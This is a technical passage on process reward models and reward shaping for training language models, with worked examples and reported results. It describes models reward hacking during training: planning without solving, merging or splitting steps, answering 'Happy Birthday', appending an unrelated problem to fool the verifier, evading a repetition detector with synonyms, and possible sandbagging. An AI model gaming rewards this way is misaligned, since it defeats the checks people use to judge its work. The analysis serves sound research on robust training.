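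| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, with the minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Both | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with both rewards used correct answers for only about 800 problems, a tenth of the total. On one of the problem sets, the runs with PRM rewards matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

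The 53.3 deserves some caution because most of its lead over outcome-only training comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy was 82.5 per cent against 60. The lead is 5 points across all five sets but only about 0.6 without AMC23. Combining the rewards did give the best average for all three models, so there is probably some benefit, but its size is uncertain. The collapse under the plain sum is much stronger evidence.

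### Which part of the system failed

Cheng and colleagues describe several ways in which models still exploited the rewards, and these have different causes.

When step scores were summed, models learned to plan without solving the problem. Asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never inserted a number. The PRM gave planning steps higher scores than calculations, where mistakes are easier to make, and summing added up this advantage across all the planning steps. Using the minimum step score instead removed the problem.

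Another problem came from the advantage baseline, an amount that the training algorithm subtracts from the rewards so that only better-than-usual responses get reinforced. One version subtracted, at every step, the average reward per step of the other responses. If this average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.6, a response with six steps loses 0.6 and is left with 0, while a response with one step loses 0.1 and keeps 0.5. Models learned to write the entire solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that marked the boundaries. Taking the minimum does not itself create an incentive to merge steps when the PRM is well calibrated. The remedy was a baseline that does not depend on how many steps a response has.

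When trained on the minimum step score without an outcome reward, models eventually stopped answering and wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or returned an empty response. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this began at about step 270, when the PRM reward rose sharply and the number of correct answers fell. Every run that relied on the PRM alone ended in reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues attribute the non-answers to the PRM, which scores a step from the question and the preceding text, so the score cannot reflect whether anything follows. A polite sentence contains no error, so it scores well. The minimum also contributes because it never penalises a response for leaving out the work. Adding the outcome reward for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

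The outcome check can also fail. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled PRM rewards, long, highly repetitive responses that ended in a correct answer appeared at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Repetition doesn't lower the minimum step score as long as the repeated text scores above the weakest step. When the researchers gave such responses no outcome reward, the models switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

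### Three exploits in ScalePRM

Experiments by Rahman and colleagues show that the way a model exploits a reward depends closely on the rule used to compute it. Their PRM is a language model that writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several rewards built from these judgements.

The simplest reward was the PRM's verdict alone, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Models learned to append an unrelated problem that they could already solve. The PRM then judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. With two of the PRM versions, the drop took 50 to 100 training steps. No rule for combining scores could have prevented it, because the verdict was wrong. A format check that allows exactly one answer and no text after it fixed the problem.

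A second reward combined the verdict with the share of correct steps:

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

The first term is an average, which explains why models split simple operations so finely. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the longer one's reward is only about 0.02 higher. But when all the responses in a group have the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO's normalisation turns even tiny differences into a full-sized training signal. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four formulas Rahman and colleagues compared.

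The collapse into a single step came from a third reward, which gave 1/K for each correct step and −1/K for each incorrect one, where K is the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to the division by K. But division by K alone gives correct solutions the same total reward whatever their length, since six correct steps earning 1/6 each add up to the same total as one step earning 1.

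Two other parts of the method break the tie. The method subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward before adding them up, which penalises responses with more steps, as the faulty baseline in PURE did. The PRM also tended to divide the giant step into its own segments and mark the first one correct. That mark then counted for the whole solution, so later mistakes did not lower its score.

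Training on the verdict alone, with the format check, gave an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9 per cent for training on the true outcome reward. Another method used the step judgements only to decide which parts of a response to reinforce. On the three sets where the researchers compared the two, it scored 44.0 per cent, against 41.1 per cent for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, though, this method's responses kept getting longer, because the PRM found few of the errors in long solutions.

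### Who draws the step boundaries

These exploits depend on the model's control over what counts as a step. Here is the text of response A, divided into steps in three ways. With a calibrated PRM, the text scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as a single step, and each of six equal parts scores about 0.97.

| Rule | 1 step | 2 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.81 | 1.80 | 5.79 |
| Sum with a per-step penalty of 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
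| Average | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Every column contains the same text, divided into steps differently. Only the product is unaffected by where the step boundaries fall, and only if the process reward model (PRM) is calibrated. If the PRM always scores sound steps slightly below 1, each added boundary lowers the product, even when the steps on both sides are sound.

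Responses have no natural boundaries between steps. *TRACES* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of a reasoning step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that divides a response into pieces and gives each piece a reward. Under this definition, an outcome reward is a PRM that always treats the whole response as one piece.

*PDCR* (2026) lists three common ways of dividing a response into steps: training the model to write explicit markers such as "Step 1", applying simple rules to the finished text, and cutting where the model's confidence in its next token changes. With markers, the model sets the number of steps directly, as in ScalePRM. Text rules give it nearly as much control if they rely on something it can easily add or omit, like the blank lines in PURE. Confidence-based boundaries are harder for the model to control,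 but they move whenever training changes its confidence.

A trainer could have a separate model mark where each step ends, or cut every response into the same number of pieces. Fixing the number removes the incentive to change the step count, but the cuts may fall in the middle of an equation and make the pieces hard to score.

Using shares of steps instead of sums does not avoid the problem. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies the density of useful steps by a penalty factor for each of four kinds of low-value step, and by a factor that favours conciseness. The penalty factors stay above zero, so no single kind of fault can reduce the reward to zero. But each depends on a fraction of the steps. If one step in four is redundant and the model splits the other three in half, the redundant share falls from 25 to 14 per cent without any change in the text. The conciseness factor would not necessarily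 change, because the response need not get longer.

Among rewards summed over steps, only potential differences have a total that doesn't depend on where the step boundaries fall, because the sum telescopes. If terminal potentials are zero, padding and stopping early don't change the total either.

The table below shows how the four manipulations affect each rule's total step reward, excluding the outcome reward. The entries apply to a calibrated PRM that scores the correctness of individual steps. The entries for Delta also require that at least two steps remain.

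| Rule | Padding | Splitting a step | Merging steps | Stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Raises the total | Raises it | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Sum with a per-step penalty c below 1 | Raises it if the filler scores above c | Raises it if the parts are small enough | Can raise it for weak steps | Raises it if the missing steps average below c |
| Average | Raises it if the filler scores above the average | Usually raises it | Can raise it for weak steps | Raises it if the missing steps score below the average |
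| Minimum | Never raises it | Raises it if the weakest step's doubt spreads over the parts | Never raises it | Raises it if the weakest step is missing |
| Product | Lowers it unless the filler scores 1 | No change | No change | Raises it unless the missing steps score 1 |
| Clip | Never raises it | Can raise it for doubtful steps | Can raise it for weak steps | Raises it if a missing step scored below the threshold |
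| Delta | No change, unless the filler comes first | Can raise it for the first step only | Can lower it for the first step only | No change |
| Potential differences, zero at the end | No change | No change | No change | No change |

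## Step rewards built from the estimated chance of success

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an approximation of each state's optimal value as the potential. People who train language models use a similar quantity, the probability that some model reaches the correct answer when it continues from a partial solution. They estimate this probability by sampling continuations and counting successes, or by training a second model to predict the result. Let Φ be such an estimate.

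### Paying for the level or for the change

A trainer can set each step's reward to Φ itself or to the change in Φ that the step causes. Suppose a model solves the ticket problem 70 per cent of the time, so Φ(prompt) = 0.7. The first step of response A raises Φ to 0.95. In response C, Φ stays at 0.7 for one step, then drops to 0.1 at the misreading. A fourth response restates the question ten times, which leaves Φ at 0.7, and then gives a wrong answer.

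| Response | Outcome reward | Sum of Φ over all steps | Sum of changes, Φ = 0 at the end | Sum of changes, Φ = outcome at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | 1.95 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| B, correct and padded | 1 | 4.95 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| C, wrong | 0 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Ten restatements, then wrong | 0 | 7.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

If the trainer rewards each step with the estimated chance of success itself, the stalling response receives a total of 7, far more than A receives even with its outcome reward. The estimates are correct, since the model could still have solved the problem after each restatement, but the trainer rewards that same chance ten times. If the trainer instead rewards the change in the estimate, a restatement earns nothing because the estimate stays the same.

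*TACO* includes a training experiment that comes close to this comparison. Its model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The training software extracts a short answer just before the tool call and another after the model has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The reward is the later score minus the earlier one, or the sum of the two in a control version.

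With the sum, a model could gain by committing to an answer early, so that both probes would detect it. The control's accuracy reward rose fastest at first, then stalled and finished below that of ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent for the difference. The sum still favours right answers over wrong ones, so the lower accuracy probably came from premature commitment during training rather than from a bad optimum.

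### Two ways to end a response

Let α be the weight on the step rewards. Without a discount, the changes along a response y add up to

B(y) = α[Φ(y) − Φ(prompt)],

so the effect on the optimum depends entirely on the number the trainer assigns to the finished response.

If the potential of a finished response is zero, the step rewards for every response add up to −αΦ(prompt). This meets the constant-total condition, so the optimal policies stay the same with or without a KL penalty. The proof in *HarnessMDP* also allows a different potential function at each time step, although the paper's experiments set all the potentials to zero. With a final potential of zero and α = 1, finishing correctly from a prefix with Φ = 0.95 earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and finishing incorrectly earns −0.95.

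The alternative is to take the definition of Φ literally. Once a response is complete, its chance of being correct is 1 or 0, so Φ(y) = R(y) and

R(y) + B(y) = (1 + α)R(y) − αΦ(prompt).

The total reward now counts the outcome both directly and through the step rewards. This rescales the outcome reward, so the outcome-optimal policies stay the same, but it weakens a KL penalty by replacing β with β/(1 + α). In the ticket example at β = 0.5, adding the step rewards at α = 1 lowers the optimal policy's share of wrong answers from 5.5 to 0.8 per cent.

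If a run with step rewards beats an outcome-only run at the same β, part of its lead may come from the weaker effective KL penalty. A fair control would be an outcome-only run with β/(1 + α) in place of β. *TACO* and *SHAPE* avoid this problem by training without a KL penalty.

### Progress measured under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that, to help a model explore, a step's reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the likelihood of eventually producing a correct response. This change is the step's advantage. They also argue that the likelihood should be measured under a separate policy, called the prover, rather than the policy being trained.

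Write Φ_μ(s) for the probability that a prover μ completes the prefix s correctly. When the model only appends text, the prover's advantage for a step is Φ_μ(s′) − Φ_μ(s). A finished response leaves the prover nothing to do, so its value there is R(y) whatever the prover is like. The total is therefore

B(y) = α[R(y) − Φ_μ(prompt)].

With exact values, every prover preserves the outcome-optimal policies and has the same effect on the KL penalty. Changing the prover changes only the constant and how the total is divided among the steps.

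Using a separate prover can make useful steps much easier to detect. Suppose a step raises the base model's chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent. Eight sampled continuations would all fail about 85 per cent of the time before the step and 78 per cent after it, so the trainer would usually see no difference. If the prover's chance rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the same step is easy to recognise. A prover that almost never succeeds, or one that recovers from nearly any mistake, is useless for this purpose because its chance of success is nearly the same after good and bad steps.

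*Rewarding Progress* reports, from theory and experiments, that a prover weaker than the base policy can still substantially improve it. A short argument helps explain why. The prover's chance of success at a prefix is the average of its chances after each possible next step, weighted by how often it takes that step, so at least one next step must have a value no lower than the current one. If a model always picks the step with the highest Φ_μ, the value never falls along its response. The final value can only be 0 or 1, so a response that starts with a value above zero must end with a correct answer. A prover that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would therefore be enough if its values were known exactly, but not if they were estimated from a handful of samples per step.

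Setlur and colleagues add a condition: the prover must distinguish between steps without being too misaligned with the base policy. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* proves a bound that makes both parts of this condition explicit, for a bonus added to the advantage of each step. The improvement from one small update is at least proportional to the sum of two quantities:

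- the variance of the bonus across the steps the policy might take;
- the average product of the bonus and the policy's own advantage.

A bonus that is the same for every available step makes both quantities zero. If the bonus favours steps from which the policy itself tends to fail, the product is negative and can cancel the benefit of the variance.

Setlur and colleagues trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict progress under such provers. Using these verifiers to guide a search through solutions gave accuracy more than 8 per cent higher than with outcome reward models, and made the search 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, they report a sixfold gain in sample efficiency. The algebra doesn't rule out faster learning, although it shows that exact progress rewards would rank complete responses just as the outcome reward does.

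### Which errors cancel

A trained verifier makes mistakes. If its estimate is Φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the error at prefix s, the error in the total is

α[e(y) − e(prompt)].

Suppose the verifier overrates one intermediate prefix by 0.3. The step that reaches this prefix earns 0.3α too much and the next step earns 0.3α too little, so the errors cancel. An error at the prompt is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect how responses rank. If the trainer sets the final value to zero or takes it from an answer checker, even a very poor verifier does not change the optimal policy, though it may slow training or temporarily send it in a bad direction.

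The estimates cancel only if both steps use the same one. At Φ = 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18. Drawing eight new continuations for the second use would leave noise in the total. This noise averages out over many responses, but it makes each training signal less reliable.

If the verifier also scores the finished response, its error e(y) does not cancel. If the outcome reward is still present, the verifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, and α is below 1, a correct answer always earns more total reward than a wrong one, but the verifier's scores determine how correct answers rank against each other. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, overrating response B by 0.05 relative to A multiplies the odds of B over A by about 1.6.

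The thinking reward in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* is a learned final score of this kind, although it estimates the quality of the reasoning instead of the chance of success. The paper trained its scoring model on 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with correct answers. A language model had judged which solution in each pair was better organised, more concise and more soundly argued. The combined reward for a response is

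R(y) × (1 − α + ασ(y)),

where σ(y) is the score, squeezed into the range between 0 and 1. At the paper's α = 0.2, a correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

The paper's "Optimal Policy Invariance" theorem fails because this final score differs between responses. Another problem is that the proof multiplies each intermediate potential by 1 or 0 depending on whether the final answer is correct, which a prefix doesn't determine.

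The factor R(y) guarantees that every optimal policy answers correctly. Without it, a large enough bonus could give a wrong answer the highest reward. But the set of optimal policies still shrinks, because two correct answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 now earn different rewards, 0.98 and 0.90.

Favouring the better-argued solution is what the method is for, and it improved accuracy as well. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five sets of science and general reasoning problems, followed by the average on five sets of mathematics problems:

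| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 17.3 / 32.5 | 27.9 / 44.0 | 27.9 / 20.4 |
| With scores from an existing PRM | 17.5 / 33.3 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 29.8 / 23.2 |
| With the thinking reward | 19.4 / 35.7 | 31.1 / 46.0 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

The existing PRM used the same reward formula, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the scores. Because all three rewards make only correct answers optimal, the gains of two to four points over outcome-only training came from how the models learned.

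### Changes measured over part of a response

*TACO* first scores the answer in the middle of a response, just before the tool call. Its sum of changes therefore subtracts a score that depends on what the model has already written. A complete sum would start at the prompt and subtract Φ(prompt), which the model cannot influence.

A response that is wrong before the tool call and right after it has a difference of 2, while one that is right both times has a difference of 0. With the paper's weight of 0.15, the first response gains an extra 0.3 before normalisation. The paper proves that a model cannot raise the difference by writing its answer early, because both probes would copy it. But the formula does let a model raise the difference by withholding its answer until after the tool call. The positive signal then reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning that left the first probe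 wrong.

This incentive is too small to make a wrong answer optimal, since right and wrong answers differ by 2 in outcome reward. The paper doesn't report any model holding back answers, and average response length fell from about 720 to 640 tokens during training. A trainer could remove the incentive by adding a probe at the start and rewarding the change between the prompt and the tool call.

*TACO* switches off the tool signal when the difference is negative and leaves the penalty to the outcome reward. With one difference per response, a model can't exploit this to collect the tool reward repeatedly. If every tool call had its own difference, however, a model could repeatedly spoil its answer without losing tool reward and then gain 2 by repairing it.

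The trained model averaged 68.1 per cent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier agent of similar size that works on images through code. The agents were trained on different data, so comparisons between versions of the same model are more informative. The five-benchmark average fell from 72.0 to 70.0 without the rule that withholds outcome credit from tool calls that changed nothing. The twelve-benchmark average stayed between 67.7 and 68.1 as the weight of the tool signal rose from 0.05 to 0.5, so the exact weight seems to matter little.

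*SHAPE* criticises an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), for leaving out a different part of the sum. MRT compares each segment's starting point with the final outcome and gives it a bonus proportional to R(y) − Φ(s_k). *SHAPE* describes these bonuses as telescoping, but over K segments they add up to

K·R(y) − [Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_K)],

which is higher if the response spends its time in unpromising states. A model could therefore gain by damaging its own chances and then recovering, which *SHAPE* calls sandbagging.

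In the paper's measurements, the share of segments that lowered Φ declined steadily under SHAPE but fluctuated under MRT, with spikes late in training. This is weak evidence of sandbagging. MRT uses each bonus as the advantage of a single segment, and Φ(s_k) is already fixed when that segment begins. A segment that lowers Φ gets no credit for the larger bonus that follows, so the incentive to lower Φ is much weaker than the sum of the bonuses suggests.

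### Step rewards that depend on how a proof ends

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them contain errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, convert these reports into step rewards:

- 1 for every tactic in a proof that succeeds;
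- −0.05 for each tactic before the first error in a failed proof;
- −0.1 for the tactic with the first error and every tactic after it.

The paper motivates the scheme with an ideal potential, the probability that a partial proof will end in a valid one. Under its assumptions, this probability rises with every error-free tactic and drops to zero at the first error. The paper also shows that the step rewards of any single proof are differences of some potential, which it constructs by starting from zero at the end of the proof and working backwards.

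That construction can't establish invariance, because it produces a new potential for every proof. The same opening tactic earns 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails, so no fixed function of the partial proof could generate both rewards. The potential of the bare theorem also varies, from −5 for a successful proof with five tactics to −20 for one with twenty, so the total reward for the longer proof is 15 higher. Kim and Yun write that they "do not claim any formal optimality guarantee".

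These totals suggest that the model should pad its successful proofs, yet average proof length stayed stable during training. A likely reason is that the method subtracts the success rate p of the sampled proofs from every tactic reward. Consider a harmless tactic that has no effect on success. It receives 1 − p in the successful proofs and −0.05 − p in the failed ones, so its average is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−0.05 − p) = −0.05(1 − p).

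Training therefore slightly favours leaving the tactic out. Without the subtraction, the average would be positive whenever p is above about 5 per cent. Removing the subtraction lowered the share of problems solved on the MiniF2F benchmark from 59.2 to 57.4 per cent. Also crediting each tactic with the rewards of all later tactics, which makes the number of tactics matter again, gave 57.5 per cent.

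A tactic can run without error and still not advance the proof. On one olympiad problem, the model applied an equation to nine pairs of numbers and then called an automatic procedure that could not handle the remaining goal. Only the failed call received the larger penalty. A good estimate of the chance of success would have shown that the nine earlier steps made no progress, but Lean checks only whether a step is valid.

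The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts by two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Outcome only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

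Many of these figures have a standard deviation of about half a point, so the 1.3-point gain over outcome-only training for STP-Lean on MiniF2F is the clearest result. The other differences are small or absent.

### Discounted differences in an undiscounted sum

The bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) telescopes only if the return discounts later rewards by the same γ, but training on text usually adds rewards without a discount. If γ is below 1 in the bonus, each step then carries the same kind of penalty as in *SHAPE*, equal to (1 − γ) times the potential at the end of the step. At Φ = 0.8 and γ = 0.95, ten idle steps lower the total bonus by 0.4. They would not lower it if the trainer also discounted the sum by γ and set the terminal potential to zero.

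Unlike an ordinary length penalty, this one is highest when the model is close to a solution. At Φ = 0.1, the same ten idle steps reduce the reward by only 0.05. A response that reaches 0.8 early and then checks its work is penalized far more than one that stays at 0.1 until a late breakthrough, even if both have the same length and answer. A useful step can also earn a negative reward. For example, raising Φ from 0.80 to 0.84 gives 0.95 × 0.84 − 0.80 = −0.002.

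With negative potentials, the penalty for idle steps becomes a bonus. For example, if the potential is the logarithm of the success probability, it is about −2.3 at a probability of 0.1, and ten idle steps yield a reward of about 1.15, more than a correct answer does.

*SHAPE* uses the mismatch deliberately to shorten responses and calls the resulting penalty a "reasoning tax". Its discount factor falls linearly from 1 to a minimum of 0.9 as a segment gets longer. *SHAPE* fixes the number of segments at 8 for the smaller models and 16 for the larger one, so a model can't reduce the penalty by merging segments. To estimate Φ, the software forces the model to answer within 16 tokens, several times at each segment boundary. This measures whether the model could answer correctly at that point, which may be unlikely midway through a sound derivation.

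The paper's proof that correct responses outscore wrong ones requires α to be below 0.5, but it counts the outcome reward once per segment. Counting it only once gives a condition that depends on the number of segments. In the worst case, a correct response pays the full charge of 0.1α at each of its K − 1 intermediate boundaries and has a final potential of zero, while a wrong response from the same prompt pays nothing and has a final potential of 1. The correct response still wins if

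α[1 + 0.1(K − 1)] < 1.

With 16 segments, α must be below 0.4. The paper's value of 0.3 is low enough, but it would be too high with 25 segments. Within these limits, the optimum remains correct but favours shorter solutions, as intended. At Φ = 0.8, the full penalty for a segment is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024, so the segment is worth writing only if it raises the chance of success by roughly two percentage points.

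Tests with other discount factors fit this account. When *SHAPE* used a factor of 0.9 for every segment, the charge no longer depended on segment length, and responses to problems from the 2024 AIME competition became 13 per cent longer. With a floor of 0.7, responses became 26 per cent shorter and performance collapsed. The paper calls this collapse mathematically inevitable because a segment that raises Φ from 5/8 to 7/8 would then earn −0.01. This claim is too strong, since a segment that left Φ at 5/8 would earn −0.19, so making progress would still earn more. But both rewards are negative, which gives the model a reason to cut its reasoning short, consistent with the shorter responses.

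The main results are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with accuracy in per cent followed by the number of tokens per response:

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1 / 6,111 | 51.9 / 4,632 | 54.7 / 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6 / 5,416 | 57.1 / 4,238 | 59.4 / 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 / 9,650 | 74.2 / 8,295 | 77.5 / 7,404 |

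Accuracy rose even though the reward penalised length, possibly in part because fewer responses failed to finish properly. After GRPO training, an unusual number of responses to hard problems ran close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens, which the paper attributes to repetitive loops. *SHAPE* largely eliminated these overlong responses.

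## How much of the guarantee survives in the training algorithm

The invariance theorems apply to a learner that maximises its expected total reward exactly. Real training algorithms sample a few responses, rescale the rewards, discount or ignore some of those rewards, and then update the model slightly. Some of these operations break the guarantee, even when the step rewards add up to the same total for every complete response.

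### What a harmless bonus changes

Because potential-based shaping leaves all advantages unchanged, a learner with exact advantages would make the same updates with and without the bonus. Any practical effect must come from exploration, noise in the estimates, or errors in a learned approximation.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves the equivalence mentioned earlier between a bonus and different starting values, for learners that keep a table of action values. Suppose two learners go through the same experiences. The first starts with the values Q₀(s, a) and receives the bonus, while the second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no bonus. Q-learning corrects a value by a fraction of its error, which is the reward plus the discounted best value at the next state, minus the current value. The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first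 learner's error. The second learner's starting values add the same amount to its error, because they are higher by Φ(s′) at s′ and by Φ(s) at s. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at the first update, and the same reasoning applies to every later update.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the values in a state, so under those rules the two learners behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that a trainer with a table of values can initialize the table to the potential instead of changing the reward. The equivalence requires a fixed potential.

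The learner's starting value estimates strongly affect exploration. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a learner crosses a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal value function as its potential, so the best action in each square has a shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative shaped reward. The learner found the route quickly when its estimates started at 0, but had not settled on it after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 makes every action turn out worse than expected, so the learner has to try them all, while starting at −1 makes the first mediocre action look good enough to repeat.

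Language models usually learn by policy gradient instead. The update is the sum over all tokens of each token's credit times the gradient of its log-probability. At any prefix, this gradient averages to zero over the tokens the policy might choose, because their probabilities add up to 1. Any part of the credit that depends only on the prefix therefore doesn't change the average update. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the −Φ(s) that shaping adds to the return as a term of this kind, called a baseline, which can reduce noise in the update without changing its average.

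In the ticket example, the first step of response A raised the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.95. For the next step, the average square of the credit is 0.11 if the credit is R − 0.7 and 0.0475 if it is R − 0.95. Both credits give the same expected update, but the update from R − 0.95 is less noisy.

The table shows what happens to step rewards with a constant total under common training procedures.

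| Procedure | Does the expected update follow the gradient of the outcome objective? |
|---|---|
| One total per response, minus the group average | Yes, but the step rewards have no effect |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | Yes for each prompt, but the prompts get different weights |
| Standardising all step rewards in a group together | Approximately, in large groups whose responses all have the same number of steps |
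| Standardising each position or turn separately | Not in general |
| Generalised advantage estimation with λ below 1 | Only if the value estimates are accurate |
| Crediting each step with its own reward only | Only if the potential is the current policy's value |
| Retraining the PRM during the run | Yes, if each update uses one version and credits all later rewards |

### Whole-response methods

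*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO as a policy gradient method in which the whole reward comes at the end and the group's average reward serves as the baseline for every token. Suppose the step rewards from a PRM total −0.7 for every response. Correct responses then earn 0.3 instead of 1, and wrong responses earn −0.7 instead of 0. Subtracting the group average removes this shift, so each update is the same as it would have been without step rewards. The guarantee holds, but the PRM's scores have no effect on the model.

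The step rewards also cancel out if the potential of a finished response equals its outcome reward R. The total reward is then (1 + α)R minus a constant. Subtracting the group average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss, the step rewards don't weaken it relative to the outcome reward.

The group average includes each response's own reward, which shortens the expected update without changing its direction. Han and Hu show that the factor is (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, so with eight responses the update is an eighth shorter.

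Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of the outcome reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the expected update is the gradient of p divided by this standard deviation, which equals the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p) instead of p. A prompt that the model solves 1 per cent of the time gets about five times the weight of one it solves half the time. Because arcsin(√p) rises with p, a model that can solve every prompt should still do so, but one that can improve on some prompts only by getting worse at others will make a different trade-off than it would if training maximised p.

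When an older copy of the model generates the responses, trainers correct for the mismatch by weighting each token with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they often clip or truncate extreme ratios. Han and Hu point out that the weighted gradients then no longer average to zero at a given prefix. A constant total is still harmless in whole-response GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes it before the weights apply. But a potential that serves as a baseline at each step no longer cancels completely. Han and Hu fix this by subtracting the average weighted gradient at each prefix, which a program can calculate by summing over the vocabulary.

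### Normalising each position separately

To use step rewards, a trainer has to give different steps different credit. Some methods first standardise the rewards separately at each position, so that first steps are compared only with other first steps. If the step rewards added up to the same total for every trajectory before standardisation, they may no longer do so afterwards.

Suppose a prompt with a potential of 0.4 has two new responses, E and F. E is correct and passes through potentials of 0.8 and 0.7, while F is wrong and passes through 0.3 and 0.6. Both end at a potential of 0. With two responses, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns the higher reward at each position into 1 and the lower into −1.

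| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, shaping rewards | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| F, shaping rewards | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| E, normalised by position | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F, normalised by position | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original totals are equal, but after normalisation F is ahead by 2. The standardised outcome reward is 1 for E and −1 for F, so adding it once brings both responses to zero. The two responses diverge at the first step, which receives credit for everything after it, so this group provides no signal in favour of the correct answer. If the weight on the step rewards is above 1, training favours the wrong answer. The division causes this by making the 0.1 difference at the last step count as much as the 0.5 difference at the first. Subtracting the averages alone would have left the totals equal.

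Standardising all the step rewards of a group together avoids this as long as every response has the same number of steps. For that case, *SocialRL* (2026) proves that crediting each turn with all later standardised rewards recovers the policy gradient's direction, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size.

If responses vary in length, subtracting the same average reward from every step can encourage the model to add unnecessary steps. When finished responses have a potential of zero, every response in the example has a total reward of −0.4. If most responses have four steps, the average step reward is about −0.1, and subtracting it adds 0.1 per step. A four-step response then totals 0, and a ten-step response totals 0.6. In PURE, a similar baseline had the opposite sign, so subtracting it penalized each step, and models learned to merge their steps.

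### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually relies on a critic, a second network that learns to predict the value V of each prefix. The prediction error at one step is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which is the reward plus potential-based shaping with the critic's estimate as the potential. Generalised advantage estimation gives token t the credit

δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Schulman and colleagues therefore interpret λ as an extra discount on shaped rewards. At λ = 1, the sum telescopes to the return minus V(s_t), which gives the correct expected update regardless of the critic's accuracy. At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, and the expected update is correct only if the critic is accurate.

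For values in between, let e(s) be the amount by which the critic overrates a prefix. Without a discount, its errors add

(1 − λ)[e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + λ²e(s_{t+3}) + …]

to the credit, apart from a term that is the same for every possible next token. Training then favours tokens that lead to overrated text. If the critic overrates the next 20 prefixes by 0.3 each, the extra credit is about 0.19 at λ = 0.95. A final reward 200 tokens away, by contrast, counts directly with a weight of only about 0.00004, so almost all the information about the outcome has to come through the critic.

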